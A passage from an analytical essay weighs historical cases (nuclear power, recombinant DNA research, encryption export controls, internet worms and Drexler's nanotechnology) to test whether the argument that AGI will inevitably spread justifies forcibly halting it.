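Aaronson has also used nuclear power as a warning to people who want to restrain AI. He argues that the anti-nuclear activists of the 1970s and 1980s were certain they were saving the world from nuclear weapons, meltdowns and radioactive waste. In his account, they burdened nuclear power with bureaucracy and drove up its cost, which made the world more dependent on fossil fuels and helped cause today's climate crisis.

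The best-known estimate of nuclear power's benefits comes from Kharecha and Hansen, in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013). They calculated that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009, along with greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 64 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. They estimated that it caused 4,900 deaths over the same period. They assumed that without reactors, fossil fuels would have supplied all the missing electricity, 95 percent of it from coal. They multiplied the electricity from each source by its deaths per terawatt-hour: about 28.7 for coal, 2.8 for gas and 0.07 for nuclear. Their death rate for coal could be too high or too low by a factor of four.

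The total depends heavily on how much coal would have replaced the reactors. If gas had replaced them instead, the number of deaths prevented would be roughly a tenth as large. The coal and gas figures come mainly from European studies and leave out deaths from climate change. Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues published a criticism of the estimate, and Kharecha and Hansen (2013) replied in *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* that they had never presumed nuclear power to be the only major alternative to fossil fuels. Their estimate also leaves out any deaths that might follow from the spread of nuclear weapons, which they thought too uncertain to quantify, and this is a serious omission for the question here.

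This estimate covers only the benefit of reactors that existed, so it leaves out the unbuilt reactors that Aaronson complains about. By the same figures, a one-gigawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time prevents about 225 deaths a year if it displaces coal, and about 22 if it displaces gas. To hold this against the activists, we would need to know how many reactors they prevented.

Nobody has a reliable number, because regulation was only one cause of the slowdown. American utilities were already canceling orders in the mid-1970s, before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, as demand for electricity slowed and borrowing became more expensive. Regulation and construction cost are also hard to separate. When a rule changes halfway through construction, workers sit idle while engineers redraw plans, and the added costs look like poor management in the accounts. Cheap natural gas later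 made reactors even less competitive. Aaronson is probably right that excessive caution cost lives, but he makes it sound like the only cause of the slowdown.

Germany's decision to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident is a cleaner case, because most of these plants were already running and the government closed them for political reasons rather than because of construction costs. Kharecha and Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 117,000 deaths in Germany between 1971 and 2009, or roughly 3,000 a year, though the true number could be four times higher or lower. Closing the reactors would cause deaths at anything like that rate only if fossil fuels, chiefly coal, replaced their output. Any share that wind and solar power supplied would do about as little harm as the reactors did.

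All this restraint came through law, licensing and protest. A forcible halt would have done the same harm, plus the harm from the force itself. Suppose that a halt in 1971 had sacrificed the 1.84 million lives in Kharecha and Hansen's estimate, and that the catastrophe to avoid was a nuclear war killing a billion people (an invented figure). If enforcing the halt killed no one, the decision rule in the previous section would favor it if it lowered the chance of that war by more than about 0.18 percentage points. That is a very small reduction, so the deaths from coal don't settle the matter on their own. If enforcing the halt meant a smaller war that killed 50 million, the reduction would have to exceed 5 percentage points. Very little in Miller's findings suggests that closing power stations would have achieved even the smaller reduction, and it might have raised the risk by removing the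 leverage that fuel supplies gave.

### How nuclear power scores

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Partly | A reactor accident is recoverable; a large nuclear war might not be |
| Spread | Partly | Thirty-one countries had operating power programs by 2017, but only nine states have the bomb |
| Defense | Partly | Containment and evacuation limit accidents, but nothing reliably stops a nuclear attack |
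| Consent | No | Inspections, export rules and treaties restrained most countries without war |
| Power | No | Rivals already had nuclear weapons when the first power reactors opened |
| Cost | No | A halt would have cost many lives and probably done little to prevent nuclear war |

These scores benefit from hindsight. In 1963 a careful observer might reasonably have expected the bomb to spread quickly and doubted that any treaty could prevent it, since the Baruch Plan had failed and the NPT did not yet exist. The bomb spread more slowly than that, so confident predictions of unstoppable spread deserve less trust, though the alarm behind them also helped produce the controls. Even in 1963, the observer could have scored power correctly. The Soviet Union was the first country to connect a power reactor to its grid, in 1954. Taken literally, the proliferation argument would have implied that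 the Soviet Union should destroy the reactors Britain and the United States were building, when both could have responded with nuclear weapons.

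## Would it have justified stopping recombinant DNA research?

Some of the biologists who learned to splice genes in the early 1970s suspected that the new organisms might spread disease or cancer. They could not say how likely that was, and finding out seemed to require the same experiments that worried them. By contrast, everyone already knew what nuclear weapons could do by the time the first power reactors opened.

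### What the biologists feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, alongside their chromosome. A scientist uses the same enzyme to cut open a plasmid and to cut the DNA of a frog or a human, then mixes the two. Because the cut ends match, some plasmids close up with a piece of foreign DNA inside. The scientist puts these back into bacteria, which copy the foreign piece whenever they divide and may make the protein it codes for. Talbot points out in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, an official's history from 1983, that the foreign piece is usually one gene or less, in a cell that has thousands of its own.

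The worry began with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to join its DNA to bacterial genes. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, his graduate student Janet Mertz began work in December 1970 on a plasmid that would carry SV40 DNA into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Mertz described the plan at a summer course in 1971. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object that if the altered bacteria settled in somebody's intestine, they might carry tumor-virus genes from person to person.

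Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Berg consulted other scientists and put off the bacterial part of the experiment. Some evidence was already reassuring, since several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40 and the data available by 1973 showed no change in their cancer rates. But nobody had tested what SV40's genes would do inside gut bacteria.

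By then Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had used plasmids to put antibiotic-resistance genes into *E. coli*. Boyer described the work at a conference in June 1973, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy gave the task to Berg.

### A pause, a conference and a rulebook

Berg's committee replied with an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), whose eleven signers included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The second would link DNA from tumor or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA able to copy itself. The signers conceded that they were acting on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile research would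 have to wait. They had no power to enforce the request, and many scientists protested. Even so, the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed.

The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide whether to resume the research. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, argued for biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. On the last morning only four or five people voted against the organizers' statement that most work should go ahead with safeguards. They included Watson, who now wanted the work to resume without detailed restrictions.

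The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched containment to the estimated risk, with the strictest standards at the start. It still ruled out some experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten liters of an organism able to make something harmful.

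In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, issued guidelines with two scales, one describing the laboratory and the other the bacteria.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Extra precautions, such as safety cabinets for some operations |
| P3 | Air that flows inward throughout the laboratory |
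| P4 | Airtight cabinets with built-in gloves, airlocks, and showers on leaving |
| EK1 | *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain unlikely to colonize the human bowel |
| EK2 | K-12 weakened so that about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain that had also passed feeding tests in animals |

A dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria per milliliter. If someone spilled one milliliter of an EK2 strain, about ten bacteria would survive, and a ten-liter spill would leave about 100,000. Weakening the bacteria reduced the danger without removing it, which helps explain why the guidelines used both scales and required special approval for large volumes.

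The guidelines bound institutions that took NIH money. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, but none passed. Many companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory there, and in summer 1976 Mayor Alfred Vellucci asked why such work belonged in a crowded city. The council imposed a moratorium. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, writes that it lasted three months and covered all recombinant DNA work, while Talbot writes that it lasted six months and covered P3 and P4 research. A board of residents, including a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, heard more than 75 hours of testimony. The board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few additions, and the city agreed in February 1977, though it banned P4 work.

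A determined scientist could get around such rules. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, a founder of the biotechnology company Biogen, avoided the delay by doing gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British biological warfare research center. Yet Biogen chose Cambridge for its American laboratory in 1980, because it wanted to be near Harvard and MIT and preferred a city that had already fought over the rules to neighboring towns that might do so at any moment.

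### Why the rules were relaxed

In December 1978 the NIH lowered most of the required containment levels and exempted the safest experiments. The agency relied heavily on what microbiologists knew about the K-12 strain of E. coli. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts had agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

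A direct test is stronger evidence than expert agreement. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the NIH, designed a direct test of the original fear. They chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in rodents and infects mice so readily that even a small amount of working virus should be detectable. They planned to put its complete DNA into K-12 bacteria, give the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection, and check the mice for infection.

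An opponent sued to stop the experiment. It was planned for Fort Detrick, Maryland, where the NIH was converting what Time's *Doomsday* called abandoned germ-warfare labs. Judge Smith (1978) found that the record showed careful consideration of the risks and proper precautions, and that an injunction would delay important scientific information.

To interpret the results, the team had to know how infectious the viral DNA was by itself. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice. Injecting a thousandth of a microgram or less could still infect them, but mice that ate microgram amounts, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

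Mice that ate the living bacteria did not become infected either, nor did mice injected with bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA. When the researchers joined two copies end to end, some of the material did infect mice after injection, though far less efficiently than the virus itself. This tumor virus's genes were much less dangerous in gut bacteria than in the virus.

The experiment covered one virus and one weak host. Its results appeared in 1979, so they supported the later relaxations more than the first. They also provided little evidence about adding genes to bacteria or viruses that already cause disease, which is closer to the current dispute over gain-of-function research. The broader record is more persuasive. By 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones, and Talbot reported no demonstrated hazard. If containment alone had been preventing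 an epidemic, some harm should have appeared as the NIH loosened it.

### The critics' best case

At the time of Asilomar, the technique had no practical uses. In 1978 scientists working with Genentech made human insulin in bacteria, and in 1982 American regulators approved it for people with diabetes, who until then had depended on insulin from pigs and cattle. Growth hormone made in bacteria followed in 1985, the year doctors discovered that hormone extracted from human corpses had given some patients a fatal brain disease. Vaccines, pest-resistant crops and much of modern genetics came later.

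If Berg and his colleagues had followed the proliferation argument, they would have looked for a way to shut other laboratories down. They believed that the work might be catastrophic, and they knew that others would soon be able to do it, since the enzymes and plasmids were passing freely between laboratories. They were among the leading experts in the field, and their willingness to give up their own experiments is good evidence that they were sincere, but they would still have been badly wrong. They would also have underestimated the harm of stopping the research, because nobody could have counted the patients who would need medicines that did not yet exist.

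A short pause is much easier to justify. With the invented values used earlier for the decision rule, a permanent stop by force is justified only if the risk of catastrophe is above 3 percent. If a seven-month pause loses 1 unit of benefit through delay and leads to safeguards that remove half the risk, it would be worthwhile at any risk above 0.02 percent. People can also end a pause if the fear turns out to be mistaken, whereas a destroyed laboratory and the trust lost with it are hard to restore.

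I think this is the critics' strongest example, because it shows that sincere alarm among experts can justify caution without coming close to justifying force. A defender of the proliferation argument can reply that the biologists were lucky to face a danger they could test safely. They could test the worst case on mice in a sealed room, and the result applied outside it. If a dangerous AGI can't be tested in the same way, that difference would be relevant, but whether it can is a separate question.

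### What Asilomar left out

Historians who returned to the conference on its fiftieth anniversary in 2025 focused more on who took part than on whether the scientists had been too cautious. In *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) argue that earlier histories neglected Europe, where the European Molecular Biology Organization helped shape guidelines on both sides of the ocean. Scheffler emphasizes the people who lived near the laboratories. In 1975 a group of left-wing scientists, Science for the People, sent Asilomar an open letter demanding public participation, but the conference never formally discussed it.

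By 2024 ninety communities in Greater Boston had passed their own rules, and the area had become the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Scheffler argues that the rules helped by giving companies and their investors stability. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted the companies anyway, but local democratic control did not stop the industry from growing.

In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025), the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall judge the fears of 1975 "greatly overstated". The other anniversary in the title is that of the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after Asilomar. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no system of verification.

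David Baltimore, who opened the Asilomar meeting, excluded biological warfare from its scope. At the close, by Fredrickson's account, a spokesman for the Soviet delegates said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. By then the Soviet government had already created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that passed for a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise while secretly developing weapons. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but continued the program, which had tens of thousands of employees.

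Biopreparat's scientists used genetic engineering from early on. Ken Alibek, once its deputy director, and other former employees have described work on strains of plague and anthrax that would resist several antibiotics, and attempts to make bacteria produce substances that damage the body. The Berg letter had asked scientists to defer similar experiments for fear of an accident. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

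So the restraint that critics admire governed only open science. Imperiale and Casadevall credit the Biological Weapons Convention with keeping the world safe from biological warfare, and note no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the fifty years since the convention began. But the Soviet Union broke the ban on developing such weapons and still never used them in war, so something besides the treaty must have kept it from using them.

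Biopreparat still gives little support for using force. Outsiders did not know where to strike, and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons. Halting open research might have slowed the Soviet scientists, who followed Western publications, but it would also have deprived everyone else of better vaccines and diagnostic tests. Inspections and better intelligence would have been far more useful.

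| Condition | As it looked in 1974 | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Unknown | Partly | The feared accidents never happened, but an engineered weapon might do unrecoverable harm |
| Spread | Yes | Yes | Thousands of laboratories were using the technique within a decade |
| Defense | Doubtful | Partly | Containment and weakened strains suffice for ordinary research, but not against deliberate release |
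| Consent | Doubtful | Partly | Open science paused and accepted rules; the Soviet weapons program did not |
| Power | No | No | Splicing genes gave nobody the means to stop others, and the worst offender was secret and nuclear-armed |
| Cost | Unclear | No | A forced stop would have sacrificed large medical benefits to prevent accidents that did not come |

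## Would it have justified banning strong cryptography or the internet?

The biologists of 1974 asked for a pause in their own work, whereas governments raised the alarm about encryption. Most of the people developing encryption thought it would make everyone safer. American officials tried for much of the 1990s to slow its spread, and their experience is useful evidence of how far a state can contain software that others already know how to write.

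### Why governments treated encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In public-key encryption, each user has two linked keys: a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message to that user, and a private key that is the only way to decrypt it. Two people who have never met can therefore communicate in secret without first finding a safe way to share a key. This lets a browser send a credit card number securely to an unfamiliar shop.

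For most of the twentieth century, cryptography served mainly soldiers and diplomats, and the government had a relative monopoly on the expertise, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The United States put encryption on its Munitions List, so exporters needed a State Department license. A department official justified this in a declaration quoted by Fletcher (1999) in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals court opinion. The official warned that if such products spread, foreign governments, terrorists and drug smugglers could hide communications that American intelligence agencies wanted to read. The worry was about losing a source of information. Unlike a bomb or a virus, encryption does not injure anyone directly.

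The first people to invent public-key encryption worked for a government. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a practical method in 1973, and the agency kept it secret. In 1977 three researchers at MIT, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, independently found essentially the same method, now called RSA after their initials, and made it public. GCHQ's four-year lead gave it no way to stop others from developing the method, because they needed only mathematics.

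### Export controls, PGP and the Clipper chip

An attacker who cannot find a flaw in a cipher can still try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. In 1992 the software industry reached a deal with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, that made certain products with 40-bit keys easy to export. Companies usually did not export products with much stronger encryption.

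| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2.3 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38 million years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^22 years |

Even with the slower computers of 1995, a French student broke a 40-bit key in about eight days using machines he could borrow. Netscape, then the leading browser company, offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. The 128-bit version was enough trouble to get that many Americans used the 40-bit one too.

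Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, had already made the limit look futile. In 1991 he released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong public-key encryption. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, because the export rules treated print more leniently. Fletcher notes that the later rules still exempted code on paper but not the same code on a floppy disk. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a printed copy of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

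The Clinton administration tried a different approach in 1993 with the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. It offered an 80-bit key, far stronger than the export limit, in return for "key escrow", meaning that the government kept a way in. It was meant to work as follows:

1. Each chip contained its own permanent key. Two government agencies each held one part of a copy, and neither part was any use alone.
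2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key for that call.
3. The chip transmitted an extra block of data containing its serial number and the temporary key, which it had encrypted with its permanent key.
4. Police with legal authority to listen would read the serial number, obtain both parts of the permanent key, and use it to recover the temporary one.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users of the Clipper chip could keep its encryption while locking the police out. They could do this by forging the extra block of data that gave police access, which took about 42 minutes on average because the chip checked the block with a code only 16 bits long. Use of the chip was voluntary, and few customers wanted a telephone to which the government held a key.

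Thirteen of the sixteen members of the committee that wrote the National Research Council's report had clearance to see classified material, and they concluded that it was not essential to the broad policy debate. The committee recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States, and that the government relax export controls without abolishing them. It wanted products with 56-bit keys to be easily exportable, and thought the government should stop promoting escrow aggressively until someone had shown that it worked on a large scale. It accepted that criminals would use encryption and that some prosecutions would suffer, so it also recommended funding new investigative techniques.

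The committee agreed with the officials that cryptography would spread. It thought that governments could hardly control it and that widespread use was inevitable in the long run, which is close to step 2 of the proliferation argument about AGI. It concluded that the government should manage the transition and help the police adapt. That was reasonable because the police could lose some cases and still adjust, whereas a premise of the proliferation argument is that nobody would survive the first failure.

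### Bernstein and the end of the controls

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. The State Department told him he would need a license to publish his academic paper, the source code, and even a set of instructions in English. He sued and won in district court, and in May 1999 an appeals panel upheld the ruling two to one. Judge Fletcher, writing for the majority, held that the rules, which the Commerce Department had by then taken over, required scientists to get permission before publishing and gave officials almost unlimited discretion. Applications referred to the President had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal.

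The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. Fletcher replied that this "would prove too much", since computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and the government's reasoning would then let officials restrain speech as well. Critics make the same charge against the proliferation argument. It was effective against the government because spoken commands would also control a machine directly.

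The opinion never became binding precedent. The appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges, and the government changed the rules before they could decide. From January 2000, companies could export ordinary retail encryption of any key length after a technical review, and programmers could put publicly available source code online if they notified the government. The court cases contributed to this change, as did foreign competition and complaints from American companies about lost sales.

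The weak keys lasted much longer than the rules that had required them. Many web servers went on accepting "export-grade" encryption for compatibility, and programmers forgot it was there. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack in which someone sitting between a browser and a server tricks them into using a 512-bit RSA key from the export era. (RSA keys have to be much longer than the keys in the table above, because an attacker can factor a number instead of guessing the key.) Breaking such a key cost about $100 in rented computing. Roughly a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted were open to the attack when the researchers first scanned for it, including the NSA's public website.

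Two months later another team published Logjam, an attack that exploited the same sort of leftover in a different method of agreeing on keys. It affected about 8 percent of the million most popular websites. Many servers shared the same 512-bit number, so an attacker could do a week of calculations on that number and then break each connection in about a minute.

Neither flaw is known to have caused a major theft, and software makers fixed both quickly. But officials in the 1990s had meant the controls to weaken foreigners' encryption for the NSA's benefit, and by 2015 the controls had left Americans open to attack by anyone with a hundred dollars. Whatever the NSA learned in the meantime counts in the controls' favor, but that is classified, so outsiders cannot say whether the controls did more good than harm.

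### What encryption has cost the police

FBI director Louis Freeh warned Congress in 1997 that unbreakable encryption would devastate the ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism. The U.S. violent crime rate is now roughly half what it was in the early 1990s, although nearly everyone carries a phone with strong encryption. Crime has many causes, so the decline doesn't show that encryption is harmless, but it is hard to reconcile with Freeh's prediction.

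Strong encryption still does real harm. In 2019, American investigators encountered encryption in 464 of about 3,200 authorized wiretaps and couldn't read the messages in 438 of them. Reports of online child sexual abuse to the main American clearinghouse fell from 36 million in 2023 to about 20 million in 2024. Part of the fall came from combining duplicate reports, but the clearinghouse also blamed the spread of end-to-end encryption, which stops a company from seeing what its users send. Leaving a child's abuser unreported is a serious harm, and defenders of encryption too often talk as if only privacy were at stake.

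Some official figures have been unreliable. The FBI said that in 2017 it could not open 7,775 phones it had legal authority to search. In 2018 it admitted counting many phones more than once, and the Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

Police have also found other ways to read encrypted messages. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators hacked EncroChat, an encrypted telephone network popular with organized criminals, and read its users' messages for months. By 2023 the operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests. This supports the National Research Council's expectation that the police would adapt, though breaking into a network takes far more work than serving a warrant on a telephone company.

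Ransomware depends more directly on encryption. The attacker's program encrypts the victim's files with a fresh key, then encrypts that key with the attacker's public key. Only the attacker's private key can undo this, so examining the infected computer doesn't help. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid about $1.1 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024, and the disruption to hospitals and businesses costs far more than the ransoms. A ban on encryption would have done little to stop this, because the algorithms are in textbooks and extortionists would have ignored the ban. It would also have taken encryption away from the victims, who use it to protect their backups, passwords and customers' records.

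### The British order to Apple

The dispute reopened in 2025, this time over stored data. Apple normally keeps keys to its customers' iCloud accounts and can unlock them when a court requires it. If a customer turns on Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature, only that customer's devices hold the keys. Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’* explains that the British home secretary reportedly issued Apple with a "technical capability notice" in late 2024. Such a notice requires a company to maintain the ability to carry out searches but doesn't itself authorize any particular search. Apple couldn't meet that requirement for customers using Advanced Data Protection, because it didn't have their keys.

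Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025 and appealed the following month. The American government objected to a demand that covered accounts worldwide, and Britain dropped it. *UK Orders Apple to Hand Over British Users' Data Amid Encryption Row* (Jackson, 2025) reported that by October the Home Office had issued a new order limited to British users. Apple has challenged that order too. The company maintains that any built-in means of access weakens its products for all users, because criminals could find and exploit it (Singh, *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access*).

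For almost two years the British government would not confirm that it had served Apple with a secret encryption notice. In November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, confirmed that it had (Martin 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The judges did not decide whether the notice was lawful, and a hearing on that is due in the first half of 2027. The government argues that a judge can authorize a search of a suspect's home, parcel or car, and that online data should be no different.

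Recent events give some support to Apple's fear. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies and reached systems used for lawful wiretaps. Officials from the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency then advised the public to use encrypted messaging.

The British case also shows that law can restrict encryption, since one notice was enough to remove a feature from every iCloud user in the country. But people in Britain can still encrypt a file with free software before uploading it, and it is disputed how many criminals would bother. Martin notes that GCHQ officials argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services when they learned that the police had access. If they are right, partial controls can catch careless offenders, while weakening protection for millions of other people.

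### The internet and its worms

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It guessed weak passwords and exploited flaws in common Unix programs, including one that handled email. It was supposed to check whether a machine already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would fake the answer to keep it out, so he had it install itself one time in seven even when the answer was yes. A machine that the worm reached seventy times would run about ten extra copies on average, and many machines slowed until they were useless.

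The usual estimate is that the Morris worm infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet, though both numbers began as rough guesses. Programmers at several universities analyzed it and circulated fixes within days. Within weeks, the Defense Department's research agency had funded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University to collect reports of security flaws and coordinate the response to attacks. A court convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and gave him probation, community service and a fine, but nobody closed the network.

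Later attacks were much larger.

| Attack | Reach | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | About 6,000 computers | $100,000 to $10 million |
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | Millions of computers | $5 billion to $15 billion |
| Code Red, 2001 | 359,000 computers in under 14 hours | About $2.6 billion |
| Slammer, 2003 | About 75,000 computers, most within 10 minutes | About $1 billion |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Over 200,000 computers in some 150 countries | $4 billion to $8 billion |
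| NotPetya, 2017 | Ukraine first, then multinational companies | About $10 billion |

These estimates are crude, since they combine lost sales, staff time and repairs in different ways, but they do show the scale of the damage. NotPetya, which the United States and Britain attributed to the Russian military, cost about 0.01 percent of world output in 2017. An attack would have to do some four thousand times as much damage every year for ten years to reach Bostrom's economic threshold for devastation.

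The shipping company Maersk was one of the worst affected by NotPetya, which wiped out nearly all its copies of the database that controlled access to its network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the office there offline. Starting from that copy, Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. It recovered partly by luck, but also because it could buy new machines and hire help from firms that the attack had not touched.

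Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describe how people reduced the threat from computer worms without restricting access to computers or the internet. Software companies improved their browsers and operating systems, tested code automatically, and got better at distributing patches. Many began paying "bug bounties", rewards for outsiders who report a flaw instead of exploiting it. In 2002 Microsoft stopped most work on Windows for about two months so its engineers could look for security problems, and in 2004 it turned on the Windows firewall by default.

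Patches only help people who install them, and Microsoft had already released fixes for the flaws behind Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry when those attacks began. WannaCry also relied on an attack tool stolen from the NSA, which had known about the flaw and kept it secret to use for spying. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their essay that attackers had the advantage for a while, when fifteen-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites, and that government action on security might plausibly have reduced the harm. Rules that made software companies pay for careless code might have helped a good deal, and they would not have required cutting anyone off from the internet.

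Politicians also worried about what people could read online. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft, by the same account, would have made it a crime to distribute any information on the internet describing how to make a bomb. The same instructions were available in libraries and bookshops, and chemists, farmers and demolition crews need some of them. The law that Congress eventually passed was narrower, covering people who knowingly help someone commit a crime but not textbooks that contain such information.

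### How encryption and the internet score

| Condition | Strong cryptography | The internet |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | No: it hides crimes and enables extortion, but society can recover | No: the worst attacks cost billions, and the victims rebuilt |
| Spread | Yes: the methods are public and run on any computer | Yes: it reached most countries within about a decade of opening to business |
| Defense | No: encryption is itself mainly a defense, and the police have other methods | No: patches and backups contain most attacks, though often late |
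| Consent | Partly: law slowed its spread and can restrict large companies, but not free software | No: criminal law and voluntary repair kept the harm tolerable |
| Power | No: knowing a cipher gives no means of stopping others | No: the United States could have closed its own network, but not those being built abroad |
| Cost | No: a ban would have exposed banks, hospitals and private citizens | No: a shutdown would have lost far more than worms have destroyed |

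Someone who takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously could dispute the first score for cryptography. If the world ever had to watch for small groups building a pathogen, encryption would help them hide, so it might contribute to a catastrophe that it could not cause by itself. But the danger would come from the pathogen, and governments could also look for it by monitoring purchases of equipment and DNA. Weakening encryption everywhere would also expose laboratories, power grids and hospitals to attacks by the same groups.

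Strong cryptography and the internet are weaker counterexamples to the proliferation argument than recombinant DNA. Even the officials who most feared encryption did not expect it to end humanity, so a defender of the argument can exclude both technologies on severity alone. They are a bigger problem for people who hope that law will contain AGI. Export controls failed to contain PGP, an encryption program that fit on a floppy disk, and would presumably fail against any AI that was as easy to copy and run. But the largest AI systems still need thousands of specialized chips, which are much easier to count than copies of a program.

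## What became of the same argument when it was made about molecular nanotechnology?

Molecular nanotechnology is much harder than encryption to exclude from the argument on the grounds that its dangers are less severe than AGI's. Its best-known advocate warned in 1986 that it could destroy the living world within days and that no treaty could reliably contain it. He also considered whether a leading power should forcibly stop everyone else from developing it, and decided against it.

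### Assemblers and grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler proposed machines smaller than bacteria, called assemblers, that would build objects by bonding molecules into place a few atoms at a time. He argued that such machines must be possible because living cells already do something similar. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, follows genetic instructions to join small molecules in the right order. An assembler would use tougher materials than protein and could make almost anything, including a copy of itself, from common chemicals.

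Drexler allowed a billion atoms for a complete self-copying system, including its computer and instructions. If it placed a million atoms per second, about as fast as the quickest enzymes work, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or roughly 17 minutes. Each copy would also make copies, so the number would double every 1,000 seconds. If only the original made copies, it would have made 36 after ten hours. The masses below assume the atoms are carbon.

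| Time | Doublings | Replicators | Combined mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | About a milligram |
| 18 hours | 66 | 7 × 10^19 | Over a ton |
| 30 hours | 107 | 2 × 10^32 | Roughly that of all life on Earth |
| 38 hours | 138 | 3 × 10^41 | More than that of the Earth |

Drexler added that the chemicals would run out long before this. Bacteria double about as fast, but they run out of food before they can bury the planet. He feared artificial replicators would be harder to starve. Artificial "bacteria" able to digest almost anything might spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust, and "plants" with leaves as efficient as solar cells might crowd out real ones. Nanotechnologists called this the grey goo problem. Replicators that doubled this fast might leave people little time to react, but the doubling calculation doesn't establish that a machine could feed on forests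 and soil at anything like that speed.

### Why Drexler wanted to get there first

Drexler went through the ways of stopping the technology and rejected each of them. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. If some researchers refrain, others will carry on.
2. If one democracy or alliance bans the research, a more repressive state may take the lead.
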